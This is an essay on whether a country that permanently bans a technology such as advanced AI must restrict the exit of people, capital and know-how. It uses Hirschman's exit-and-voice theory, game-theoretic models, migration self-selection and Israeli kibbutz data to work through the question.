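# Exit Restrictions and Technological Restraint: Can a Society That Gives Up a Technology Let People and Money Leave?

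## What restraint is, what can leave, and the argument in five steps

Technological restraint is a society's lasting decision not to develop or use a technology that others use or could use. States have practised it with nuclear weapons, nuclear power and human cloning, and some politicians and researchers now propose it for the most advanced artificial intelligence. A restraining society practises restraint while at least one other society does not. The other society may grow richer with the technology, which is a problem for the restraining society because residents who want a share of that wealth can move there and take their money with them.

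One argument concludes that a society that gives up a powerful technology can last only by limiting the freedom to leave. If that is right, anyone who wants one country to give up such a technology for good must eventually accept something like a closed border, which most supporters of these bans would hate.

### Restraint, regulation, pauses and poverty

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas describes restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. The computer scientist Bill Joy used an older word, "relinquishment", in a 2000 essay urging the world to give up technologies that are too dangerous. Both words concern whether to have a technology at all. Regulation instead sets rules for a technology that a country keeps, as when it licenses and inspects nuclear reactors.

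In practice, regulation and restraint can be hard to tell apart, because a rule that nobody can meet has the same effect as a ban. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, points out that American law permits new nuclear plants, yet nuclear capacity has stayed roughly flat since 1990, in part because regulators could keep tightening the rules. Some proposals for AI raise the same question. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, rejects an American bill to outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human thinking. He prefers wording that would let developers build stronger systems once they have shown an independent authority that they can control them. Whether that counts as regulation or restraint depends on whether any developer ever meets this requirement.

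A pause is meant to end. Biologists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. But a pause can become permanent. Barnett gives the example of Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which the government first meant to last three months and which became part of a plan to phase out every plant. The difference between a pause and a permanent ban probably matters a lot for exit, since few people will sell a house and emigrate over a six-month halt, while a permanent ban removes the reason to wait. Marcus makes a similar distinction, accepting a temporary pause of perhaps several years but calling a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind".

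A country that lacks a technology because it cannot afford it is not exercising restraint either. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases in which somebody had a large incentive to pursue a technology and held back. It separately lists those in which worry about harm to others, or an ethical objection, outweighed the incentive. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, is on that list, with a forgone value of one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century.

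Maas warns against the opposite mistake of assuming, in hindsight, that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Not all of Maas's own cases were deliberate. Japan's Tokugawa shogunate kept up a firearms ban for 250 years (and forbade its subjects to travel abroad for most of that time), but in England nobody built mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A fair test of restraint is whether the society would soon have the technology if it lifted the ban. People leave poor countries in large numbers anyway, so an outflow from a poor country with a ban is weak evidence about the ban.

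### What leaves, and how states hold it back

Exit is the departure of people, capital, firms or know-how from a society. The term comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who paired it with voice, the attempt to change a society from within by complaint, protest or vote. Loyalty is the attachment that makes a person stay, at least for a time, when they would be better off leaving. An engineer who thinks a technology ban is foolish can take a job abroad, campaign for repeal, or accept the ban out of attachment to the society. Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, adds that exit and voice do not exclude each other, and many emigrants keep campaigning after they leave.

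People are the most visible to leave, but capital is easier to move. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, quotes Adam Smith as observing that a landowner is necessarily a citizen of the country where the land lies, while the owner of capital "is properly a citizen of the world". Firms can move a subsidiary or their head office out of a country whose policies they dislike.

Know-how differs from the other things that can leave because it spreads by copying, so the society it leaves still has it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the recent example of OpenAI's o1 model, whose announcement alone, with a graph of performance against computing power, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Know-how can also go abroad without its owner crossing a border, so border guards would not notice it leaving. The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely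 backfire* predicts that researchers in a country with a pause would work remotely for laboratories based elsewhere.

An exit restriction is any state measure that forbids leaving, makes it costly or requires permission. The crudest kind stops nearly everybody. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political liberty, gives North Korea as an example and says such blanket bans are rare today. *Leaving matters*, by de Haas and Vezzoli, finds that only a shrinking number of strong authoritarian states with closed economies are willing and able to impose them.

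Other states require permission to leave. Eritrea issues exit visas, generally for a single trip, and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Explanatory notes to General Country of Origin Information Report on Eritrea* (2025) quote a finding that officials set the period of validity inconsistently and arbitrarily. An exit ban is a narrower measure that forbids a named person to leave the country, as when border police turn back a dissident at the airport. *6 Ways a Government Can Stop You From Leaving*, published by IMI Daily, a trade outlet for people seeking second citizenships, also lists military call-up and withholding or cancelling travel papers. Ukraine has barred most men of fighting age from going abroad during the war with Russia.

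A state uses different tools to restrict the exit of money and know-how. A capital control limits or taxes the movement of money across a border, for example by capping what a resident may send abroad in a year. An exit tax falls due when a person or firm moves its residence abroad, so a founder who emigrates might owe tax that day on the gain in unsold shares. To restrict know-how, a state can require a licence to send technical drawings or software to a foreign customer.

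### Two harms, and one imagined country

A hypothetical country of ten million people bans a technology that its larger neighbour uses. The two share a language and an open land border, and both start with an average income of $40,000. Income per head then grows by 1.5 percent a year in the country with the ban and by 3 percent next door. After ten years the neighbour is 16 percent richer per head, and after thirty years 55 percent richer.

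Exit could hurt this country in two ways. The first is depletion, the loss of people or money the society needs to function. Hirschman reports that emigration from Ireland in the late 1950s ran at 15 per thousand residents a year, high enough that the Irish talked of a dying country. At that rate the imagined country would lose 150,000 people a year, some of them the nurses and taxpayers it can least spare. Losing capital also depletes a country. Smith wrote that an owner who removes his capital ends all the industry it had maintained.

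Relocation is the harm done when people who leave continue the forbidden work elsewhere. Suppose that 2,000 residents know how to build the banned technology and 200 of them cross the border. They make up only 0.002 percent of the population, so their departure causes little depletion. But if they set up a laboratory on the other side, the banned work continues where the country can't stop it.

Which harm a government should fear depends on what the ban is for. Some bans protect only the home population. A country that closes its reactors because its citizens do not want to live beside them has achieved its aim even if every reactor engineer finds work abroad. Its government may be glad to see them go, since they would otherwise have lobbied to reopen the reactors. Depletion can still hurt such a country. Other bans aim to stop a technology everywhere, because an accident with it would kill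 people on both sides of any border. Supporters of a ban on superintelligent AI usually reason this way. For them depletion is a drawback, perhaps a serious one, but relocation defeats the purpose of the ban. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* points out that an American moratorium would have no force abroad, where governments and companies would go on investing.

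How bad relocation is also depends on what the leavers add to the country they join. Two hundred specialists add little to a neighbour that already employs a hundred thousand, but if they are the only people in the world who can do the work, the neighbour cannot do it without them. So relocation should worry a country at the front of a field far more than one at the back. The danger of depletion depends on a country's size, and small countries have more to fear. Hirschman observes that a large country can easily absorb an inflow that is a critical loss to the small country it came from.

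Exit restrictions have to cover far more people to prevent depletion than to prevent relocation. A government that relies on them to prevent depletion has to hold back a large part of the population, or at least of its skilled members. To prevent relocation, it needs to hold only 2,000 people and their files, and can let the other 9,998,000 people leave.

### The argument

Pieces of the argument turn up in different places, some of them more than twenty years old. Put together, it runs:

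1. A society that gives up a useful technology falls behind those that keep it.
2. The gap draws away people and capital, the most mobile first.
3. The outflow undoes the restraint.
4. Only limits on leaving stop the outflow.
5. Such limits are illiberal.

Therefore a society pays for lasting restraint with its openness.

The claim about falling behind has the most literature. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil answered Joy that relinquishing technological advance would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will split the world's economies as the Industrial Revolution did, though it grants that AI's future impact is uncertain and considers only what economists can measure today.

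Forethought sets out a mechanism. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size for ever. If AI can do the work of people, however, output can buy more labour, which makes more output, and growth itself may speed up. A simple curve with this property is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. On this curve the growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast and the gap widens by itself. The funder Coefficient Giving gets a widening gap from a fixed delay, with an analogy from cycling: a rider thirty seconds behind on the flat is much further behind, in metres, on a descent. In numbers, an economy with a ten-year lead is 22 percent larger than its follower when both grow at 2 percent a year, and 2.6 times as large when both grow at 10 percent. RAND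 has coined the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AI that feeds on itself until it becomes lasting dominance.

Countries that fall behind normally catch up by copying. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century by adopting technologies that others had paid to invent, and Forethought treats this as the best reason to doubt that a leader could leave everyone behind. A restraining society has ruled out copying the technology it restrains. It can still trade, and if the technology makes the neighbour's goods cheaper, the society will receive some of the gain. Forethought also concedes that most economists do not expect even human-level AI to speed up growth much.

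The argument also depends on the word "useful", because only a technology whose gains stay largely with its users can open the kind of gap the argument requires. A country that refuses to take part in geoengineering enjoys the same cooler climate as the countries that pay for it, so it forgoes nothing its neighbours have. States abandoned most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes that Maas counts, but nuclear weapons would not have raised their citizens' wages.

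Barnett compares the pull of such a gap to that of tax havens. Governments have repeatedly tried to get rid of havens, yet capital still flows to whichever country taxes it least, and the gains from AI could be much larger than the gains from being a haven. The skilled, the young or the rich would also be over-represented among those who leave, because they find it easiest to move.

The outflow could then undo the restraint in two ways. Depletion could reduce revenue until voters decide they can no longer afford the ban. Relocation could defeat the ban directly if it was meant to stop the technology everywhere. But departures may also make the ban easier to keep, because the people who leave over it are likely to be the ones who most wanted it lifted.

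The argument depends heavily on the word "only" in the fourth step. Hirschman compares Ireland, which responded to mass emigration with a new economic policy, with East Germany, which built a wall, so at least one government has tried something else. The problem could also be avoided if every country gave up the technology, since nobody would have anywhere to go for it. Barnett doubts that this would eliminate the need for coercion, and thinks that plausibly nothing short of a global police state could keep AI paused for more than a few decades, but admits that this conclusion is uncertain. On that view, worldwide surveillance would replace the force that one country would have used at its border.

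The remaining charge is illiberalism. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another early reply to Joy, calls relinquishment a utopian fantasy that coercive enforcement would turn into a "frightening dystopia". The charge is easy to accept for a wall with armed guards, and international law recognises a right to leave one's country, but it is harder to accept for a tax on unsold shares. An argument that depends on every exit restriction being illiberal is therefore weaker than one that objects only to walls.

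The conclusion depends on all five steps. If each step has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about one in three.

Much of the evidence on how opening or closing a border affects a state comes from East Germany, whose mass exit is the best documented of modern times. East Germans were leaving a dictatorship with a planned economy. Technological restraint did not cause the exit, since the government wanted all the modern industry it could get. The case is therefore an analogy. It can show how people behave when a richer country with the same language is within reach, and what a government gains and loses by shutting them in. It can't show whether a ban on a technology would ever create so wide a gap between countries.

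## How leaving and protesting affect each other

A ban on a technology lasts only as long as the people living under it keep choosing it, or at least tolerating it. Each departure changes who those people are, and may also change how loudly those who stay complain. Hirschman studied this connection between leaving and protesting for more than twenty years, starting with *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a short book mostly about firms and other organisations that covered states only briefly.

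### Why the best critics leave first

Hirschman's book considers a firm, school or government that begins by accident to serve people worse, and whose managers may not have noticed. A dissatisfied member can leave, so that the organisation loses money or members, or can stay and complain. Either response may alert the managers in time to fix the problem. Hirschman thought economists had neglected complaint and political scientists had neglected leaving. He quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who disliked the "cumbrous political channels" that parents must use to change a school and wanted to give them vouchers so that they could move their children instead. Hirschman answered that the direct way for parents to express their views is to state them.

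Leaving and protesting interfere with each other. For example, the teaching might get worse at a public school with 500 families, 50 of whom care a great deal about it. These 50 families study the exam results, know the head teacher, and would run any campaign for better staff. If a good private school opens nearby, they move their children first. The public school loses a tenth of its pupils but nearly all of its potential campaigners. Many of the remaining 450 families would sign a petition, but few would write one, and the head teacher may even be glad to receive fewer complaints.

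Hirschman had seen this pattern in Nigeria, where the railways kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who most needed a reliable service switched to lorries, so the railways lost their most troublesome critics. Losing these customers' business put little pressure on the railways to improve, because they could fall back on public money.

Loyalty slows this down, and a loyal member can use the extra time to campaign. If ten of the fifty families went to the school as children and can't bear to abandon it, someone may write the petition after all. The political theorist Brian Barry complained in 1974 that Hirschman used loyalty as an "ad hoc equation-filler" to explain almost any outcome. Barry also pointed out that people face two choices, whether to leave and whether to speak. Someone can therefore stay and say nothing, as most people who dislike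 a policy probably do.

Dowding and colleagues (2000) reviewed thirty years of research on the theory in *Exit, voice and loyalty* and called the results "somewhat disappointing". They blamed the theory's apparently simple scheme, which lumps together different kinds of leaving, complaining and attachment. After 1989, Hirschman also had to explain why leaving and protest had grown together in East Germany that year. Easy exit can therefore weaken protest, but it does not always do so.

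### Societies that anyone could walk out of

In his 1978 essay, Hirschman argues that a state cannot exist if people can leave with very little difficulty or expense and routinely do so when something displeases them.

The evidence comes from anthropologists who lived among peoples without states. Claude Lévi-Strauss reported in 1944 that a Nambikuara chief in central Brazil who gave too many orders, kept too many women or failed to find food would soon lose followers to a better-run band. A band's membership could change beyond recognition within a few months. Among the Kayapó, also in central Brazil, the losers of a formal duel had to leave the village. The Mbuti of the central African rainforest moved camp about once a month, which gave quarrelling families a chance to settle apart. Hirschman thinks the habit of leaving reinforces itself, because people who end disputes by walking away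 have little reason to build institutions that would settle them by argument, and so voice stays weak.

Hirschman cautions against assuming that empty land explains the kind of society these peoples had. They lived in thinly populated forest or savannah and always had somewhere to go, but empty land has also existed alongside very different kinds of society. The Dutch scholar H. J. Nieboer argued in 1900 that landlords turned to slavery where labourers could otherwise have found land of their own. Around the same time, the American historian Frederick Jackson Turner credited the open frontier with American democracy. Nieboer's account is uncomfortably close to the argument that restraint needs closed borders, because he describes people who depended on others' labour using force to keep it once leaving became easy.

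The thesis is easier to accept for states that have not yet formed than for existing ones. Hirschman's cases show that authority does not develop where everyone can easily leave, but not that an established state dissolves when leaving gets easier. Citizens of the European Union may settle in any of more than two dozen countries, yet each country still has a government that collects taxes.

Much also depends on what counts as "almost nothing". Someone who emigrates today has to find a job and a home, often in another language, and sees less of their family. Even in the imagined open-border country, a nurse who leaves has to sell a flat and pass the neighbouring country's licensing exam. A state may well need leaving to be somewhat difficult, but distance, language and family usually make it so even without a law.

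### When departures make a government less afraid

Easy exit may also have helped countries become freer. Before 1914, European states let enormous numbers of people emigrate to America, although earlier governments had long prohibited it. Emigration eased population growth and removed people who might have made trouble. Hirschman writes that the ships carried "anarchists and socialists, reformers and revolutionaries". One statistical study of Italy in the decade before the First World War found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher.

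Many of the states that lost these people were extending the vote at the time. Hirschman suggests that rulers could more safely give a say to those who stayed because many of the discontented had left. He also wonders whether Greece, Portugal and Spain became democracies more easily in the 1970s because so many of their workers had gone to France and Germany.

Hirschman offers this as a conjecture, and he looked for earlier discussion of the idea but found none. The Italian figures fit it, but districts that lost many emigrants may also have had different kinds of farming and weaker unions, which could explain the figures instead. Relief also doesn't always make rulers generous. Hirschman thinks it obvious that the emigration of dissenters strengthens an authoritarian regime in the short run, and many such regimes have deported their opponents for that reason.

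The French statesman Turgot wrote in 1778 that America's offer of asylum would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened", because their subjects could now escape bad ones. He hoped the threat of exit would worry governments into improving, whereas Hirschman conjectured that actual departures improve them by making them less worried.

### A model with numbers

Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, turned Hirschman's theory into a game between the leaders of an organisation and its members. The leaders control a policy that divides a benefit, here 100 units, between the two sides. If the members receive x, the leaders keep 100 − x. Members who leave get q_C elsewhere, after the cost of going, and the leaders are then left with q_L. Together q_C and q_L come to less than 100, so a departure wastes something that the two sides could have shared. This is the surplus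 from avoiding exit:

S = 100 − q_C − q_L.

The members move first and decide whether to organise. Organising costs them w, which covers time, risk and the trouble of getting people to act together. If they don't organise, the leaders make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and they have no reason to offer more than q_C, since that is just enough to make people stay. If the members do organise, the two sides bargain and split the surplus equally:

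x = q_C + S/2.

Organising therefore wins the members half the surplus, and they do it only when S/2 is greater than w.

Suppose that leaving is worth 40 to the members and would leave the leaders with 20, and that organising costs 25. Half of the surplus of 40 is 20, which doesn't cover the cost of organising, so the members keep quiet and receive 40 while the leaders keep 60. The members get something only because they are free to leave, but an observer who saw nobody leaving or protesting might think that this freedom made no difference.

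Now let the leaders make it harder to leave:

| Exit policy | Value of leaving to members | Half the surplus | Cost of organising | Do members organise? | Members end with | Leaders end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 40 | 20 | 25 | No | 40 | 60 |
| Small exit tax | 32 | 24 | 25 | No | 32 | 68 |
| Heavy exit tax | 20 | 30 | 25 | Yes | 25 | 50 |
| Closed border | 0 | 40 | 25 | Yes | 15 | 60 |
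| Closed border, protest suppressed | 0 | 40 | 45 | No | 0 | 100 |

The small tax moves 8 units from the members to the leaders. Nobody leaves, so nobody pays it, but it weakens the threat of leaving that had kept the leaders' offer high. The heavy tax backfires because it gives the members enough to gain from organising. They win a policy worth 50 to them, compared with 40 under an open border, but they lose 25 to the campaign, and both sides end up worse off than before. Closing the border only brings the leaders back to the 60 they started with.

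Leaders of this kind do best when they both close the border and suppress protest. Gehlbach finds that such leaders always have an incentive to make protest harder, but may or may not want to restrict exit, because closing the border leads to the protest they fear. The members are worse off in every row below the first. Whatever numbers are used in the model, making it harder to leave can increase protest but never leaves the members better off.

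Whether members organise also depends on how much departures would hurt the leaders. Suppose that members are free to leave, and that an exodus would reduce what the leaders have from 20 to 5. Half the surplus rises to 27.5, so organising becomes worthwhile, and the members end with 42.5. Gehlbach gives a Russian example of the reverse. In the 1990s many workers did not strike over long delays in their wages, apparently because their employers dominated the local labour market and had little to fear if anyone quit.

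Loyalty can leave members worse or better off, depending on how it affects them. If attachment only makes leaving more painful, it lowers the value of leaving from 40 to, say, 32, and the leaders offer only 32. If it makes people feel that they ought to fight for the place, it may instead lower the cost of organising from 25 to 15. The members then campaign, win 60 and keep 45 after costs. A restraining society that relies on patriotism to keep its engineers would benefit from finding out which effect it has on them.

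Gehlbach's model leaves out Hirschman's fifty families. It treats all members as identical and fully informed, so the leaders always offer just enough to keep everybody, and no group of demanding people can leave first. Easy exit still weakens voice in the model, but only because people with a good way out already get decent terms and gain less by organising. Gehlbach says later models should include differences among members. Their omission is serious for a technology ban, because the people who want to leave over a ban are unlikely to resemble the people who voted for it.

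### Does a protest need a threat behind it?

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, go further and treat the threat to leave as the source of all influence. Their game begins after a government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. The citizen can leave and get E, accept the loss and get 0, or protest, which lowers the citizen's payoff by c. After a protest, the government either returns the benefit or ignores the citizen, who then decides again whether to leave. Keeping the citizen is worth L to the government.

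The solution comes from working backwards. A citizen who gains nothing by leaving will stay whatever happens, so the government can ignore the protest. If the citizen would leave, the government compares L, its payoff from giving way, with 1, its payoff from keeping the benefit and losing the citizen. A protest therefore succeeds only if the citizen has somewhere better to go and the government values the citizen more than the benefit it took.

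With E at 0.3, c at 0.2 and L at 1.5, the citizen protests, the government gives way, and the citizen gets 0.8. If a new exit restriction lowers E to −0.1, the citizen stays silent and gets 0, while the government keeps the benefit and the citizen, for a total of 2.5.

A government that foresees all this will not take anything from such a citizen in the first place, so the most powerful people in a country may be those who never have to protest. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a Swedish business family whose motto means "To be, not to be seen" and who were reported in the late 1990s to control 40 percent of the national stock market.

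In this model, however, "exit" covers any withdrawal of support, including voting against the government or putting a child in private school. Citizens of a democracy that closed its border would still have this kind of exit, because they could desert the governing party at the next election. The result shows that a government with nothing to lose will not listen. Elections give most democratic governments something to lose, so the result doesn't show that people who can't emigrate are powerless.

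The political scientist Leonard Schoppa thinks both models leave out the central question of politics, which is how people come to act together. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply to Clark and colleagues, Schoppa (2022) argues that people often do so because they have no way out. Normally each person would prefer to let others take the risk of protesting. But in an example Schoppa borrows from the political scientist Luis Medina, a dictator multiplies the price of water by five. Nobody can live without water or find a cheaper supply next door, so a few people protest, others see them and join, and the protest grows. Neighbours who have lived side by side for decades are also easier to organise than people who keep moving.

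On this account, protest can work long before it threatens anyone's hold on power, because it shows rulers how much people will bear. A ruler who doesn't know that limit can increase the burden in steps and retreat at the first sign of unrest. Elected governments have more reason to watch for such signs, since they want to keep their voters.

Schoppa concludes that governments respond well when leaving is very easy and when it is nearly impossible, but badly across a wide range in between. In that range, leaving is too hard to serve as a threat, yet people are not trapped enough to organise, and most stay and say nothing. If so, a modest exit tax could leave citizens with less influence than either free exit or a ban on leaving. Gehlbach's numbers have a similar dip, where a small exit tax lowers what members get without provoking them to organise.

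Schoppa derived this pattern by reasoning, has not measured it, and calls for experiments to test it. The reasoning also depends on protest being fairly safe. North Korea lets almost no one leave, yet its government has not become responsive, presumably because protesters there risk their lives. Schoppa also slightly overstates the weakness of voice in Gehlbach's model by saying that it has no power unless people can leave. In that model, members organise more readily as leaving gets worse, and they still win a policy worth 40 when leaving is worth nothing to them, although their bargaining power comes from the damage their departure would do.

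For a democracy that gives up a technology, Schoppa's account seems to me the wrong one only in its optimism about closed doors.

A government there can fall without anyone emigrating, so protest matters even when the border is closed. But a government that has just stopped its citizens from leaving also has a new reason to penalize protest, and the bottom row of the table shows what it stands to gain.

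### What an open door does to support for a ban

In both models, greedy leaders are in conflict with their members. A popular technology ban instead divides the public, so some people use their voice to seek repeal and others use it to defend the ban.

Suppose the imagined country has six million voters, 52 percent of whom support its ban. Over some years, 400,000 voters emigrate and lose the vote, and three quarters of them oppose the ban. Support among those who remain rises to just under 54 percent. Emigration raises support whenever the ban is less popular among those who leave than in the country as a whole. That seems likely when people leave because of the ban, but less certain when they leave for other reasons, like a nurse who approves of the ban but can earn far more in a neighboring country.

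Emigration would act as a safety valve, as it did before 1914, but the people leaving would be voters rather than revolutionaries. If the government shut the border instead, the 300,000 opponents would stay, with a new grievance and no way to escape it. Schoppa expects people to organise under those conditions. An exit restriction meant to protect the ban could therefore create the movement that repeals it. The government could suppress that movement, but then the public would no longer really be choosing the ban.

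Letting people and money leave can still weaken support for the ban. The people who stay may change their minds as hospitals lose staff and taxes rise to make up for the departures. In the example, the ban loses its majority if about one in fourteen of its remaining supporters changes sides. A government can also give in before the voters do. By Clark and colleagues' reasoning, a government that depends on a few large investors who could easily move may weaken the ban without any of them having to ask in public. Supporters of the ban would find this pressure hard to counter because they would not see it.

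The ban also needs people who understand the technology, because definitions go out of date, loopholes appear, and inspectors need advice. Those people are likely to have the best offers from abroad, whether or not they approve of the ban. If they leave, the country, like the school that lost its fifty families, could have too few people able to fix the ban, even if most voters support it.

On balance, allowing exit probably strengthens public support for a ban, provided that the outflow stays small and the government does not depend on a few people who can leave. However, stronger support at home does nothing to prevent relocation. The 200 specialists who might leave are too few to affect a vote, but their departure may remove some of the ban's best-informed opponents from the debate.

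## How a gap in living standards becomes an outflow

Suppose two countries start with equal incomes, and incomes in one of them then grow faster by d a year. After t years the ratio between them is

R = e^(dt).

If d is 2 percentage points, people in the faster-growing country earn about 1.5 times as much after 20 years and 2.7 times as much after 50. If d is 10 points, they earn about 7.4 times as much after 20 years. How far a society falls behind by giving up a technology therefore depends on how large d is and how long it lasts.

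Many bans would leave d at zero after a short adjustment. If a country that spends 4 percent of its income on electricity closes its reactors and the price rises by a quarter, it becomes 1 percent poorer once, whereas a country with d at 2 points falls that far behind every six months. Giving up a technology that keeps improving a single industry lowers income more in the long run, but still not by much. If the industry makes up 5 percent of the economy and its productivity would have grown 4 points a year faster with the technology, d is 0.2 points and the ratio after 50 years is 1.1.

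d comes near 2 points only if the technology raises productivity in most industries, as electricity did, or speeds up invention itself. Output per person in rich countries has grown by roughly 2 percent a year over the long run, so a d of 2 points could mean that the restraining society stagnates while its neighbour grows at a normal pace. A d of 10 points would need something like the accelerating growth that might follow if AI could do most people's work.

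### Who goes first

Higher pay abroad is only part of what people weigh up. A person leaves when the gain from going exceeds the cost of moving plus the value that person places on staying:

W_abroad − W_home > C + S.

W is a year's pay in each place, and C is the cost of the move, spread over the years the person expects to be away. S, which includes loyalty, is what the person would give up each year to stay near family, speak their own language or live under laws they approve of.

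In the imagined country, incomes grow by 1.5 percent a year, while those in the country next door grow by 3 percent. The gap in average pay is about $7,300 a year after ten years and $34,600 after thirty. A nurse on average pay whose C and S add up to $10,000 would leave in the thirteenth year. A colleague who believes strongly in the ban might have a total of $40,000 and stay for more than thirty years.

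The economist George Borjas used this rule in 1987 to work out which people migrate. *Self-selection* (Williams 2015), written for economics students, explains that the answer depends on how much each country pays for skill. If the destination pays more for skill than the home country does, migrants come disproportionately from among the home country's most skilled people.

For example, let s measure a worker's skill from 0 to 1. Annual pay, in thousands of dollars, is 30 + 20s at home and 32 + 40s next door, and C and S total 12 for everyone. The gain from moving is 2 + 20s, which exceeds 12 only if s is above 0.5, so the outflow is selective and the more skilled half leaves. If the neighbour grows richer and its pay rises to 37 + 40s, the threshold drops to 0.25 and people of middling skill start leaving too. But if the neighbour pays 50 + 4s, so that skill earns little extra there, the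 less skilled half leaves instead.

A society that gives up a technology loses its most skilled people first if the technology makes skilled workers abroad more productive. If machines abroad instead do the skilled work and push down the pay of accountants and programmers, the society might lose its cleaners and builders first.

Borjas built on an older model by A. D. Roy, in which each worker has a different skill for each occupation and can use only one of them. The lecture notes *Roy Model Simple Case* describe this as the model's main departure from earlier work. It matters for a technology ban because an engineer who specialises in the banned technology can earn nothing from that skill at home and perhaps a great deal abroad. That engineer has a reason to leave on the first day of the ban, when average incomes in the two countries are still equal.

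Denmark is a good test of the theory because its pay is unusually equal, so skilled Danes should gain most by leaving. *Self-Selection of Emigrants*, by Borjas, Kauppinen and Poutvaara, uses administrative records of the entire Danish population to compare the earnings of emigrants and stayers before the emigrants left. At almost every income level, a larger share of emigrants than of stayers had earned more than that amount. Immigration rules abroad, which often favour the skilled, do not explain the result.

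### When departures cause more departures

Some public costs, such as interest on the national debt and pensions already promised, stay the same when people leave. Each departure leaves fewer taxpayers to pay for them, which gives the next person a stronger reason to go.

Suppose the imagined country has five million taxpayers and fixed costs of $50 billion a year, or $10,000 each. The neighbour's taxpayers pay $10,000 throughout. The sum of C and S is spread evenly across the population from zero to $40,000, so a pay gap of $4,000 makes a tenth of the taxpayers leave. Each remaining taxpayer must then pay $11,111. This raises the gain from leaving to $5,111 a year, which brings the total who leave to 12.8 percent. Taxes rise again, but by less, and the outflow stops when 14.1 percent have left.

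Larger gaps give different results:

| Pay gap per year | Share who leave for the pay alone | Share gone when the outflow stops | Tax on each person who stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 5% | 7% | $10,700 |
| $4,000 | 10% | 14% | $11,600 |
| $7,000 | 17.5% | 27% | $13,600 |
| $9,000 | 22.5% | 37.5% | $16,000 |
| $10,000 | 25% | 50% | $20,000 |
| $11,000 | 27.5% | It never stops | – |

Going from a gap of $2,000 to one of $4,000 costs the country another 7 percent of its taxpayers. Going from $10,000 to $11,000 costs it everybody. In general, if g is the pay gap, F the fixed cost per taxpayer at the start and A the highest value of C + S in the population, the outflow stops only if

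√g ≤ √A − √F.

With A at $40,000, the country tips when the gap reaches $10,000, in year thirteen. With A at $90,000, it tips at $40,000, in year thirty-three. Stronger attachment to the place delays the tipping point by twenty years, but as long as d stays above zero, the gap keeps widening and eventually passes any fixed limit. The limit may not be fixed, though, because as people grow richer they may also be willing to pay more to live where they like.

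The outflow does more damage if the people who pay the most tax leave first. If the first tenth to leave had paid a fifth of the taxes, the others would have to pay 25 percent more instead of 11 percent. Other effects work in the country's favour. As people leave, houses get cheaper, employers raise pay for skills that have become scarce, and the government needs fewer schools. No real country would empty out completely, since its government would cut pensions, default on its debts or repeal the ban long before that. Repeal is the outcome that matters for the argument about restraint, and it could come well before the tipping point.

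### A society that shared its income and let members leave

Israel's kibbutzim are collective villages, the first of which opened in 1910. For most of the twentieth century they pooled everything their members earned and divided it equally, and any member could leave at any time. By 1995 there were 268 kibbutzim with 120,000 members. Although they gave up unequal pay rather than a technology, their most productive members were in much the same position as skilled workers in a restraining society, because better-paid work was available nearby.

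In *The Limits of Equality* (2007), the economist Ran Abramitzky assembled data on the wealth and politics of 184 kibbutzim and how equally they shared income. He used a separate sample of 4 percent of all Israelis, linked between the 1983 and 1995 censuses, to identify which individuals had moved.

More than a fifth of kibbutz members left between the two censuses. Members who had at least finished high school were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave. Those in highly skilled jobs were over 8 points more likely to leave, and those in low-skilled jobs over 9 points less likely. In the city, those who left earned more than city natives with similar observable characteristics. *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* (Abramitzky 2004) found that people who moved from the city to a kibbutz were less productive than the city residents who did not. The kibbutzim screened applicants to try to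 prevent this.

Abramitzky argues that so many productive members stayed because the kibbutz owned everything. "You can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house," he told Stanford Magazine. Members had no private property and lost their share of the common wealth when they left.

Suppose half the members of a kibbutz could earn 100 outside and the other half 60, and the common property yields K per member. Equal sharing gives everyone 80 + K. The productive members stay if that is at least 100, so K must be at least 20, which is half the difference between the two outside wages. If K is only 10, an equal share is 90 and the productive members leave. To keep them, the kibbutz has to pay them 100, which leaves 80 for each of the others. If K is below 20, the kibbutz must therefore accept either departures or inequality.

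Abramitzky used events in the 1980s to test this. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily while inflation was reducing the real value of their debts. In 1985 the government stopped the inflation with a programme that included very high interest rates, and kibbutzim that had borrowed at the wrong moment could not repay. New rules also ended the practice of kibbutzim guaranteeing one another's debts. Kibbutzim that had had similar living standards suddenly differed greatly in wealth, and Abramitzky argues that the differences were largely due to luck.

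Richer kibbutzim lost fewer people. While all kibbutzim still shared equally, each step up a four-step credit rating was associated with an exit rate 0.57 points lower, after controlling for factors such as size and members' age. Most kibbutzim later let pay vary with earnings, but one that was a standard deviation wealthier than average had about a 26 percent chance of keeping full equality, compared with 14 percent for an average one. Belonging to the more socialist of the two main kibbutz movements raised the chance from 13.5 to 23 percent. Ideology helped to preserve equality, but Abramitzky found no sign that it reduced exit.

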